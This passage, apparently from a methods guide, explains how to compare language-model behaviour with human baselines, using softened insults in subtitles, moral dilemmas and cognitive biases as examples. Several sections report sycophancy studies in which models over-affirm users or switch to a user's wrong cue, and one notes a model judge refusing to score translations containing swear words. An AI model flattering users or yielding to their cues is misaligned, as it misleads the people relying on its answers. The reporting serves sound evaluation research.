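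People and the model should also have the same access to their earlier answers. A person who translates 30 scenes in a row remembers the earlier ones and tries to be consistent. A model also becomes more consistent when its earlier answers are in the same conversation, but a new conversation doesn't include them. If people work through a series, the model should receive the same series in one conversation.

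Time is harder to match between people and models. A rushed subtitler may leave out an insult just to save time. A model has no equivalent deadline, although developers can limit how much it reasons before it answers. Nobody has established how many minutes of human work correspond to a given amount of reasoning. An auditor can give people the time the job normally takes, then check whether changing the model's reasoning limit changes its behavior.

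### One model is not a crowd

It is cheap to ask a model the same question 1,000 times. Lin warns against treating the answers as though 1,000 people had given them. They all come from one set of weights, so they resemble repeated answers from one person more than single answers from many, and treating them as separate participants makes the result look far more certain than it is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning a study around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of answers. (The next section covers how many an auditor needs.)

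People's answers also vary mostly because individuals differ, while a model's answers vary because of random choices during decoding. An auditor can nearly eliminate the model's variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Consistent answers from a model therefore may not mean that it is more "certain" than people are. To make the two comparable, an auditor can give each participant a few scenes twice, some time apart, and compare the model's variation with the variation in each person's own answers.

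### Who scores the results?

The same raters should score human and model answers on the same scale, without knowing which is which. In research on machine translation, the raters are usually crowd workers, because they cost less than experts. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* examines three factors that can affect a comparison between people and machines: the choice of raters, the quality of the human translations, and whether raters see the surrounding text.

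Blind scoring doesn't help if the scale measures the wrong thing. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compares answers from models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 with popular human comments on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the human comments to sound more receptive, or open to the other person's point of view, while keeping their conclusions. The rewritten comments scored higher for social sycophancy, or excessive affirmation of the person asking. Some of the measured gap between models and people could therefore reflect the models' warmer tone rather than a greater willingness to excuse bad behavior.

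The answers a scorer leaves out also matter. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done, counting only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the typical model gave only 885 such answers. The paper's conclusion also held under broader definitions, and any baseline with many unscored answers needs this kind of check.

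Model judges can also leave items unanswered. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* reports that a Llama model refused to judge some translations because of swear words, most of which expressed anger at an event rather than attacking anyone.

Published studies often leave out details that others would need to repeat the scoring. Mei, Hsu and colleagues found this in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, a review of human evaluations of long generated texts. They read 284 papers from 2023 to 2025 and used a language model to help analyze more than 1,800 others.

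### Existing texts or new participants?

Existing texts show what people did when they had a real reason to do it and no researcher was watching. They are also plentiful and inexpensive to collect. But the auditor cannot change the instructions those people received, and how the texts are selected can determine the result. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models endorsed the writer's action in 51% of these posts. That figure measures how often they contradicted the community's verdict, but not how much more often they excuse people than an ordinary commenter would. For the study's general requests, which were not selected by verdict, human answers endorsed the action 39% of the time.

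Even that figure comes from unusual answers, since the researchers used top-voted comments and advice from professional columnists. They note that these answers probably reflect American norms. A random sample of comments would have been closer to what people typically say.

Recruiting people gives an auditor control over the task but makes the setting more artificial. *ActTraitBench* (2026) collected human responses to its own behavioral scenarios through an online survey. All the participants answered in Chinese, and the paper warns that the results may not hold for other languages and cultures. Where possible, an auditor should use both recruited participants and existing texts. If the participants behave much as people did in comparable texts, the artificial setting has probably not changed their behavior much.

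### Contaminated baselines

A model may have read the test during training. Lin points out that the questions in a widely used personality test appear word for word on the web. Models can give stable, humanlike answers to such questions, but the pattern can disappear when researchers reword them. The same could happen with well-known moral dilemmas, such as the runaway trolley that Barabadi and colleagues used, because people have discussed them online for years. A model that translates a famous film by reproducing its published subtitles has copied a translator's choices, so its output is weak evidence of how it treats insults elsewhere.

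New material reduces this risk. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference lecture, describes a test with puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" An earlier study had found that GPT-3 did about as well as people or better on similar puzzles. When researchers rearranged the alphabet, people did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. An auditor of behavior can likewise put a familiar conflict into a new setting and check whether people and the model both respond as they did before.

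Model output can contaminate the human baseline too. An online survey respondent may paste the questions into a chatbot, and a recent "human" translation may be a machine draft that a translator corrected. Such data moves the baseline toward the model under test and can make a model-specific habit look human. STREAM's sample text addresses this by giving the experts internet access but no AI assistance. For translation, choosing texts from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 only partly solves the problem, because translators were already correcting machine drafts by then.

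**Older texts are less likely to contain AI writing but more likely to be in the model's training data, and for recent texts the reverse is true.** The safest baseline therefore uses unpublished material and people who work under supervision. If the auditor only wants to know what clients receive from professionals today, participants should be free to use AI tools, because those tools are part of the job. That baseline can't show what the model learned from people.

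### Example: softened insults

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model softens insults more than professional subtitlers do when translating from English into French. The numbers of people and scenes below are illustrative.

| Choice | Specification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 native French speakers with at least three years of paid subtitling work, recruited through several agencies | One agency's house style could dominate the results |
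| Texts | 60 new, unpublished scenes: 20 with insults, 20 with swearing aimed at nobody, 20 with neither | The model cannot have memorized them, and the last 20 show whether everything becomes more polite |
| Brief | An adult drama for a streaming service, with notes on the characters and a limit on line length | People and the model know the same things about the job |
| Instructions about insults | None for half of the participants; the others must keep insults as strong as in English | This separates a default habit from an inability to translate insults |
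| Conditions | A supervised working day, with dictionaries but no translation software or chatbots | The answers are people's own |
| Stakes and pay | The normal professional rate, and a real screening with the subtitles | The work has consequences, but no particular treatment of insults earns more |
| Model runs | The same scenes in the same order, under both sets of instructions and several wordings of the brief | One lucky or unlucky wording cannot decide the result |

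The recruitment notice should describe a study of subtitling and not mention insults, just as FeldmanHall and colleagues told participants that the study was about economic decisions. The auditor can explain the real purpose afterwards.

For scoring, the auditor can follow Ferrara and colleagues, who gave raters written definitions and examples, collected two independent ratings of each sentence, and let raters answer "difficult to say" when a sentence lacked context. Their four-step scale is less suitable because its top two steps, "derogatory" (insults to people) and "taboo" (obscenity), differ in kind as well as strength. A cruel remark without obscene words would rank below a cheerful "holy shit". The auditor could instead ask how offended the character should be, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

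French raters would score the French subtitles one whole scene at a time, without knowing who or what had written them. Rating whole scenes lets them credit a subtitler who moves the vulgarity to another line, as Moreau's subtitlers sometimes did. Comparing French with French also avoids the problem that a 5 from French raters may not mean the same as a 5 from English ones. The auditor would need bilingual raters only to establish how much each group had softened the original, and would count refusals separately.

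Suppose the subtitlers' versions average 4.6 and the model's average 3.1 when neither is given instructions about insults. When both are told to keep the insults' strength, the averages are 5.2 and 5.1. The model can evidently translate the insults, but by default it makes them milder than professionals do. If the model's average had stayed at 3.1, the auditor would look for a safety rule that overrides the instruction, or for a gap in the model's knowledge of French insults.

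Before relying on the human figures, the auditor should compare them with existing subtitles. In the series Moreau studied, the French subtitles kept an equivalent swearword 27% of the time. The new scenes can include "fuck" and "shit" in much the same mix of exclamations and adverbs as that series. If participants without special instructions keep an equivalent swearword 60% of the time, the supervised setting or the brief may have changed how they work, and the auditor should find out why the rates differ before comparing the model with them.

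## How close must model and human results be?

People and a model will almost never produce identical results on the same task. How much difference is acceptable depends on the claim. Showing that a model leans in the same direction as people takes less evidence than showing that it leans equally far. A model that matches people on average may still differ from them in most individual cases.

### Measuring the shift

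In the invented subtitling study in the previous section, insults scored 4.6 out of 7 for offensiveness in the professionals' subtitles and 3.1 in the model's. The gap of 1.5 points is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the insults would have been if nobody had softened them. The auditor therefore needs a neutral reference, *N*, as well as the human result, *H*, and the model result, *M*. The human shift is *H* − *N* and the model shift is *M* − *N*. Dividing one by the other gives the shift ratio:

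shift ratio = (*M* − *N*) / (*H* − *N*)

Subtitlers who had to keep the insults' strength averaged 5.2. Relative to this neutral reference, people shifted by −0.6 and the model by −2.1, a model-to-human ratio of 3.5. For Jiang's dependency distances, the ratio is (3.17 − 3.68) / (2.55 − 3.68), or about 0.45, so o3-mini simplified a little under half as much as the human translators.

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), bin Ahmad and Takemoto had 52 models choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They measured how strongly each feature of the possible victims influenced the choice. A score of 0 means the feature has no influence, 1 means it always determines the choice, and a negative score means the opposite preference. Each score is therefore already a shift from a neutral reference of 0. The results include an example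 of every kind of ratio.

| Shift ratio | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | People show the pattern and the model hardly does | Later versions of GPT-3.5, sparing the young: about 0, against 0.5 in people |
| Between 0 and 1 | Same direction, but weaker in the model | GPT-4o, sparing the young: 0.2 against 0.5 (ratio 0.4) |
| Near 1 | Similar direction and size | Early GPT-3.5, sparing people over pets: 0.7 against 0.6 (ratio 1.2) |
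| Above 1 | Amplification | GPT-4, sparing pedestrians over passengers: 0.5 against 0.1 (ratio 5) |
| Below 0 | Opposite direction | GPT-4, sparing fit people over unfit ones: −0.1 against 0.2 (ratio −0.5) |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the prompts were the ones Takemoto had used before, so the flaws that Oh and Demberg found may have distorted some scores.

The ratio of 5 is also less precise than it looks. Because both scores are rounded to one decimal place, the unrounded ratio could be anything from about 3 to 11. The ratio becomes unstable when the human shift is small and is undefined when people do not shift at all. An auditor should always report both shifts along with the ratio.

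The neutral reference needs as much care as the human baseline. Jiang used original Chinese writing, but if such texts also differ from the translations in subject, the ratio will partly measure the subject. A control version of the task can also provide the reference. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) paired a control version with a test version for each of 30 biases. One of these was anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen. In the control version, they asked a model what percentage of a resource to allocate to some purpose, and its answer is the neutral reference. In the test version, they first asked whether it would allocate more than, say, 87%.

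If people and the model differ even on the control version, the auditor should measure each one's shift from its own control result. In the subtitling example, the model averaged 5.1 when told to keep the insults' strength, so its shift is −2.0 and the ratio is 3.3.

Published comparisons often report standardized effect sizes, which are harder to interpret because they depend on how much the answers vary. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models and found effects two to three times as large as in people. Some of this difference may be amplification, but less variation in the models' answers can also produce larger standardized effects. If people and a model both shift by one point, but the model's answers have half the standard deviation, the shift divided by the standard deviation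 is twice as large in the model, even though the shift ratio is 1.

Models can also show a weaker bias than people do. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models for omission bias, a reluctance to risk harm by acting even when doing nothing is riskier. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine. The models, which were imitating particular people, refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

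### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose an auditor checks 50 scenes subtitled by people and 50 subtitled by a model. The people removed the insult in 5 scenes (10%) and the model in 10 (20%). A standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.16, so the auditor reports no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the model could remove insults slightly less often than people do, or much more often. With so few scenes, the test would miss a true doubling from 10% to 20% about seven times in ten.

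A non-significant result is only an absence of evidence for a difference, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains. The auditor needs about 199 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

An auditor who wants to claim a match needs an equivalence test instead. The test assumes that the two results differ by at least some margin, and the auditor needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the model's rate is more than the margin below the human rate, and the other checks whether it is more than the margin above. If the auditor can reject both possibilities, the results are equivalent within the margin. This happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference fits entirely inside the margin.

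Showing a match usually takes more data than finding a large difference. Suppose both true rates are 10% and the margin is 5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of success, with each one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of cases per group is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² ≈ 617

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and reflect the 5% level and the 80% chance. Because the margin is squared, halving it to 2.5 points would require about 2,467 cases per group.

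With 617 cases in each group, observed rates of 10% for people and 11% for the model would count as a match, because the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 4 points, within the auditor's 5-point margin. If the model's rate were 13%, the interval would extend to about 6 points. The auditor could then show neither a difference nor a match, and should say so. With 10,000 cases in each group, rates of 10% and 11% would differ significantly but still count as a match, because the difference would be reliably smaller than 5 points.

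The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any two results match if the margin is wide enough. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between raters. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases the margin on how much human annotators differ from one another, which suits a claim that a model is no more unusual than another person would be. A safety audit may need a narrower margin, since a 5-point rise in a dangerous behavior could matter a great deal even if people vary by more than that.

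The same test works for shifts. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) applies it to the difference between the human and model effects, which is the right comparison when people and the model start from different neutral answers.

### Repeated answers are not separate cases

Sampling a model's answer to 62 prompts ten times each would give 620 answers, enough to reach 617, but they would not be independent cases. Survey researchers correct for such repetition by dividing the number of answers by the design effect, which gives the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula for the design effect as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. This correlation is 0 when such answers are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 when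 they are identical. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 620 answers are equivalent to about 113 independent cases. If the correlation were 1, they would be equivalent to 62.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports that it analyzed 8,830 responses as though they were independent, although they came from only 350 prompts. With about 25 responses per prompt, even a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt gave a design effect of 5.15. The effective sample was therefore about 1,716 responses, and the published confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The main conclusions held up when the researchers compared prompts instead of responses.

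For a claim about how a model handles new situations, testing more situations helps more than making small changes to a prompt. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models, but used only 220 scenario templates. The study filled in each template in 25 ways, for example by changing a tradesperson's job and the tool whose weight they wanted to estimate, and wrote each version at five levels of detail. Each bias had only 20 to 40 templates, and that number matters more for such a claim than the number of responses. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), the standard formula for confidence intervals is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred cases.

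Human answers form clusters too. If 40 subtitlers each translate the same 20 scenes containing insults, the auditor has 800 subtitles but only 40 people and 20 scenes. If the model translates those scenes too, the auditor can compare it with people scene by scene, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends. This paired comparison cancels out differences between mild and harsh scenes, so it usually needs fewer cases than the figures above. Even so, 20 scenes could reveal a large gap on a seven-point scale but would hardly be enough to show that two rates match within 5 percentage points.

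### Do the same cases trigger the pattern?

People and a model could each remove 10% of insults without ever removing the same one, so the auditor has to compare their decisions item by item.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, did this with 433 short problems about everyday events, given to 142 people and 46 models. People answered 71% correctly. Gemma-4-31b was about as accurate, but the smaller gemma-4-12b, at 61%, came closest to people in which problems were hard for it. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 answered 90% and 87% correctly and resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. An auditor who compared only average accuracy would have judged gemma-4-31b more humanlike than gemma-4-12b.

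In one problem, coffee is sitting on a table when Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose "colder". When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% did, presumably because people associate stew with stoves. Across a set of problems that varied only in such details, gemma-4-12b was even more sensitive to the wording than people were. Its results correlated moderately with theirs (0.40).

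The correlation an auditor can expect between model and human results depends on how reliable the human results are. If only a few people answered each question, their averages vary a lot by chance, and even a perfect model of human behavior could not predict that variation. Researchers estimate the reliability of human results with the split-half method. They randomly divide the participants into two halves, calculate each half's average on every question, and correlate the two sets of averages. They repeat this many times and take the mean correlation, *r*.

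Each half is smaller than the full sample, so *r* understates the full sample's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), corrects for this, and the square root of the result is the ceiling, the highest correlation that a prediction without noise could be expected to reach. If the halves correlate at 0.60, the full sample's reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is about 0.87. A model that correlates with people at 0.80 would then be close to the ceiling.

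A model can even match one half of a human sample better than the other half does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) examined how answers to survey questions varied with respondents' ideology. The two human halves correlated at only 0.35, while one model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. This does not mean that the model was more humanlike than people, because sampling noise affects both human halves, while the model's predictions have none of their own.

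*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison for 50 models across 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning. The researchers calculated *R*², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's averages account for. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.59 on experiments with text, while two full groups of people would be expected to reach 0.93. To check that faulty copies of the experiments didn't explain the gap, the researchers reran 15 experiments with new participants. The new human averages matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84, while Gemini scored 0.62.

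In one experiment, Fred tells a friend that his new laptop "cost $51". People gave the literal price a probability of only about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as $50, $500 and $1,000. Gemini gave the literal price 100% in every run. But Gemini's answers matched people's almost perfectly in some other experiments, and the match could vary greatly even between experiments from the same paper, so an overall score is weak evidence of how close the match is for any particular behavior.

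*R*² also cannot detect amplification. If a model shifted exactly three times as far as people on every item, its *R*² would be 1. The auditor needs the shift ratio to compare the sizes of the shifts and the item-level comparison to check where the pattern occurs.

### Do the same factors change the behavior?

Moreau's French subtitlers usually kept a swearword in exclamations but rarely kept a matching one for the adverb "fucking". They kept 45% of the two groups combined. A model that kept 45% of each group would match this average without reproducing the effect of grammar on the subtitlers' choices. An auditor should therefore calculate a separate shift ratio for each condition that affects human choices, such as grammar, genre or the audience's age.

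Models are less reliable on this kind of test. Cui and colleagues found that models reproduced 73–81% of main effects, in which one factor changes people's answers, but only 46–63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the influence of another. Models also produced significant effects in 68–83% of the experiments where people had shown none. An auditor should therefore include conditions that do not affect people, because a model that responds to every change will also respond to the changes that affect people.

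A factor can also influence models and people in the same way but to different degrees. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked models how likely it was that a hospital worker who had just performed surgery was the doctor rather than the nurse. People's answers depended somewhat on whether they had first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. The order of the questions affected GPT-4o more than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most.

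### Is the model's spread narrower?

When the estimates came first, all 210 of Claude's answers to the surgery question were exactly 100%. Wu and colleagues measured this lack of variation more broadly by running each question repeatedly. GPT-5.2's answers had 72% of the variation found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro's had 38% and Claude Opus 4.7's had 10%.

Part of this gap is expected because all the runs come from one model, but it still affects what an auditor can claim. A model may give the average human answer every time and never do what a large minority of people would. The auditor could then accurately say that the model behaves like the average person, but not that it behaves as people do.

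Asking the model to predict how a group of people would answer produces a more humanlike spread of answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reduced the median distance between the model's distribution and the human one from 0.29 to 0.11 in text experiments, where 0 is a perfect match. But these predictions measure what the model can predict about people, so an auditor studying the model's own behavior has to use the answers it gives for itself.

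### What a close match cannot show

**A model could match people in direction, size, items, factors and spread without learning the pattern from them.** The task may push both towards the same behavior. A match on many separate items makes coincidence less likely but does not rule out a shared cause, because items that are difficult for people may be difficult for any system.

The model may also have memorized published results. Wu and colleagues tested for this by showing models the materials from 175 experiments and asking which paper they came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact title for 29 of them, and the similarity between its guesses and the real titles was not significantly related to how well it matched people. This makes memorization a less likely explanation for the overall results, though a model might have absorbed an experiment's findings without being able to recall the paper's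 title.

To look for a cause inside the models, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching off the heads most sensitive to details such as coffee or stew sharply reduced gemma-4-12b's resemblance to people, while switching off those most sensitive to a problem's logical structure had less effect. The experiment identifies parts of the model that produce the resemblance, but it cannot show how they came to work that way because the researchers did not vary the training.

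A poor match does not rule out inheritance either. A model could learn from human subtitles to soften insults, then soften them far more after a developer's safety training. Another could learn the whole habit from safety training, and both could have a shift ratio of 3.5.

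## At which stage of training does a pattern appear?

If a model softens insults because it exaggerates a habit learned from human subtitles, it should already have softened them a little before post-training. The base model would be less likely to do this if the softening came only from safety training. An auditor who can test both the base and tuned models can look for this difference.

### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

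The auditor gives the base model and the finished model the same task and measures how far each shifts from the same neutral reference. In the invented subtitling study, that reference was 5.2. People softened insults by 0.6 points, and the finished model softened them by 2.1. If the base model averaged 4.5, a shift of 0.7 points, then two-thirds of the finished model's softening would have appeared in post-training, and the auditor would look to pretraining for the rest.

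| Base model | Tuned model | Likely reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the pattern | Has it equally | Pretraining produced it | The pretraining text contained chatbot output |
| Has it weakly | Has it strongly | Post-training strengthened it | The two versions received different prompts |
| Lacks it | Has it | Post-training created it or brought it out | The base model did not follow the task |
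| Has it | Lacks it | Post-training suppressed it | The audit missed the situations where it survives |

Some developers release the intermediate versions of a model, which allows a finer comparison. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied the habit of giving the same answer repeatedly when many would do. They followed it through the four released stages of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, the model said "Monarch" all 30 times it was asked to choose a random popular butterfly. The researchers wrote 4,442 requests like this and counted the model as fixed on an answer if it gave that answer in more than 65% of tries.

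The base model was fixed on an answer for 17.8% of the requests. The share rose to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after a final stage of training with automatically checked rewards.

Vo and colleagues then put each request into 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Fixed answers that persisted across the scenarios were almost as common in the base model (9.8% of requests) as in the finished one (12.6%). Those that depended on the original wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Most of the fixed answers that post-training added were therefore sensitive to wording. For instance, the base model always gave 1 as its "random number". After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave 42 in 73% of tries with the original wording, but in only 13% of the scenarios.

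### Why base models are hard to test

A base model may continue a request with more requests instead of answering it, so Vo and colleagues put each request after "Q:" and had the model continue after "A:". Part of the rise from 17.8% to 35.8% could come from this difference in format. Small differences in format can have large effects, as Oh and Demberg found when they changed only the labels on two options. The later rises are more reliable evidence because all three tuned versions can answer an ordinary request.

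In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead gave base and tuned models identical text. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user believed the answer was C. They counted a case only if the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the cue's answer with it.

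| Model family | Times the base model followed the cue | Times the tuned model did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the tuned model accounted for almost all cases of following a misleading cue. A base model that answered fewer questions correctly also had fewer chances to be misled, but that could hardly explain a difference between 11 cases and 5,950.

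Identical prompts can still put a base model at a disadvantage, because it hasn't been trained to respond to a user's opinions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) addresses this with a test that leaves out the user and states the wrong answer as a bare fact, using the same phrasing for the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then measured the attention heads that carry a stated opinion into the answer. The heads already did this in the base model, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect in the tuned one (0.116 against 0.051). The same base model followed a cue only 11 times in the other experiment. The two results are compatible, because a component can exist in a model and still be too weak to change its answers.

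A base model can also appear unbiased because it doesn't understand the task. If it answers yes-or-no questions at random, it will say "yes" half the time however the auditor words them, and its bias score will be zero. The auditor should include some questions with obvious answers, and treat a score of zero as meaningful only if the base model gets those right.

Qwen2.5-7B, the exception in the table, may have picked up an assistant's habits before post-training began. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it, though the experiment could not test this explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes a related problem with Qwen base models, some of which improve on benchmarks even when training rewards them at random. That should happen only if they have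 already seen material much like the test.

Recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output, so a habit in a recent base model may not come from people. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing a base model that predates ChatGPT, or by choosing one with public pretraining data, such as Olmo, and searching that data for chatbot text.

### Moral dilemmas and the answer "no"

The comparison can help explain a difference between models and people that researchers have already measured. Cheung, Maier and Lieder used it in the last of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). An earlier version circulated as *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024).

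In the first study, a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models responded to 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the remaining dilemmas, which were moral ones such as whether to report unethical practices, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing.

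The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice was sometimes a "yes" and sometimes a "no". Most of the models leaned towards "no" under either wording, but people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. It is contradictory to answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help.

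A third study repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. When asked about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

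The two biases therefore relate to human behavior differently. The lean towards "no" has no clear human counterpart in these studies. Omission bias was an amplified human pattern in the first study, but Dolan reports that participants did not show it in the everyday dilemmas, so the model was not exaggerating their behavior there.

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chat-tuned model, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. Only the chat-tuned model showed strong omission and yes–no biases. They concluded that the biases probably arise when developers tune models to be chatbots.

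Centaur makes this conclusion more convincing because it shows that further training does not always produce the biases. Centaur had also been trained on experiments, which partly addresses the concern that base models misunderstand the task. But the comparison covers only one model family and cannot show which part of chat tuning was responsible. A bias that arises during chat tuning could still have a human source, for example if raters preferred cautious advice.

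Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the choices people made. In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model predicted people better than its tuned version in almost every pairing. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it has grown over time, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16 in successive generations of Qwen's instruction-tuned models.

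Binz and colleagues found the same effect with different prompt formats. They also checked whether tuned models had become too certain to capture the variety in human answers. If that fully explained the effect, a tuned model's most likely answer should have matched people's choices at least as often as before tuning, but it matched them less often. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) likewise found that post-training sharply reduced the variation in models' estimates of people's views but made those estimates less accurate on average. These broad results make post-training a sensible first explanation to check when a model differs from people, but a particular pattern could still have arisen earlier.

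### Cross-tuning

Two companies can tune their models in similar ways and still get models that behave differently. Testing each model before and after tuning would not show whether the difference came from the base models or the tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates these causes by cross-tuning, or tuning two base models on each other's data.

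The researchers used two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo is usually tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each base model on each dataset separately, three times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the order of the training examples. This gave them 12 tuned models.

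They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, most of them from the paired control and test scenarios that Malberg and colleagues wrote. Scores run from −1 to 1 and are positive when the model shifts in the direction expected of people, negative when it shifts the opposite way.

Changing only the random seed could change the sign of a score. For status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three versions of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. An auditor who tested only the third would have reported a humanlike bias, the opposite of what the first two showed. All three scored similarly on a knowledge test (45%, 46% and 45%), so models with similar ability can have different dispositions. Averaging over seeds helped, but the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

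To see which models resembled one another, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. They summarized the distances with the silhouette score:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is a model's average distance from the others in its own group, and *b* is its average distance from those in the other group. The score is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The score averaged 0.104 when the researchers grouped models by base model and 0.028 when they grouped them by tuning data. Random groups scored 0.014.

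The base model was therefore a better guide to a model's biases than the tuning data, although 0.104 is still a low score. On average, models with the same base were about 11% closer together than models with different bases. Sharing tuning data made them about 4% closer. When the comparison used scores for individual scenarios, the tuning data had a weaker but statistically significant effect. Itzhak and colleagues found the same overall pattern in six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral.

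The clearest example is belief bias, people's tendency to accept a logically valid argument more readily when they find its conclusion believable. "All fish have wings, and salmon are fish, so salmon have wings" is valid, but many people would hesitate to accept it. The table gives the scores for valid arguments, averaged over the three seeds.

| Base model | Before tuning | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
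|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

All six tuned versions of OLMo scored below zero and all six versions of T5 scored above zero, whichever data they had trained on. Few of the other biases separated the two models this consistently. For the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a more valuable gamble, three of the four combinations of model and training data had scores on both sides of zero.

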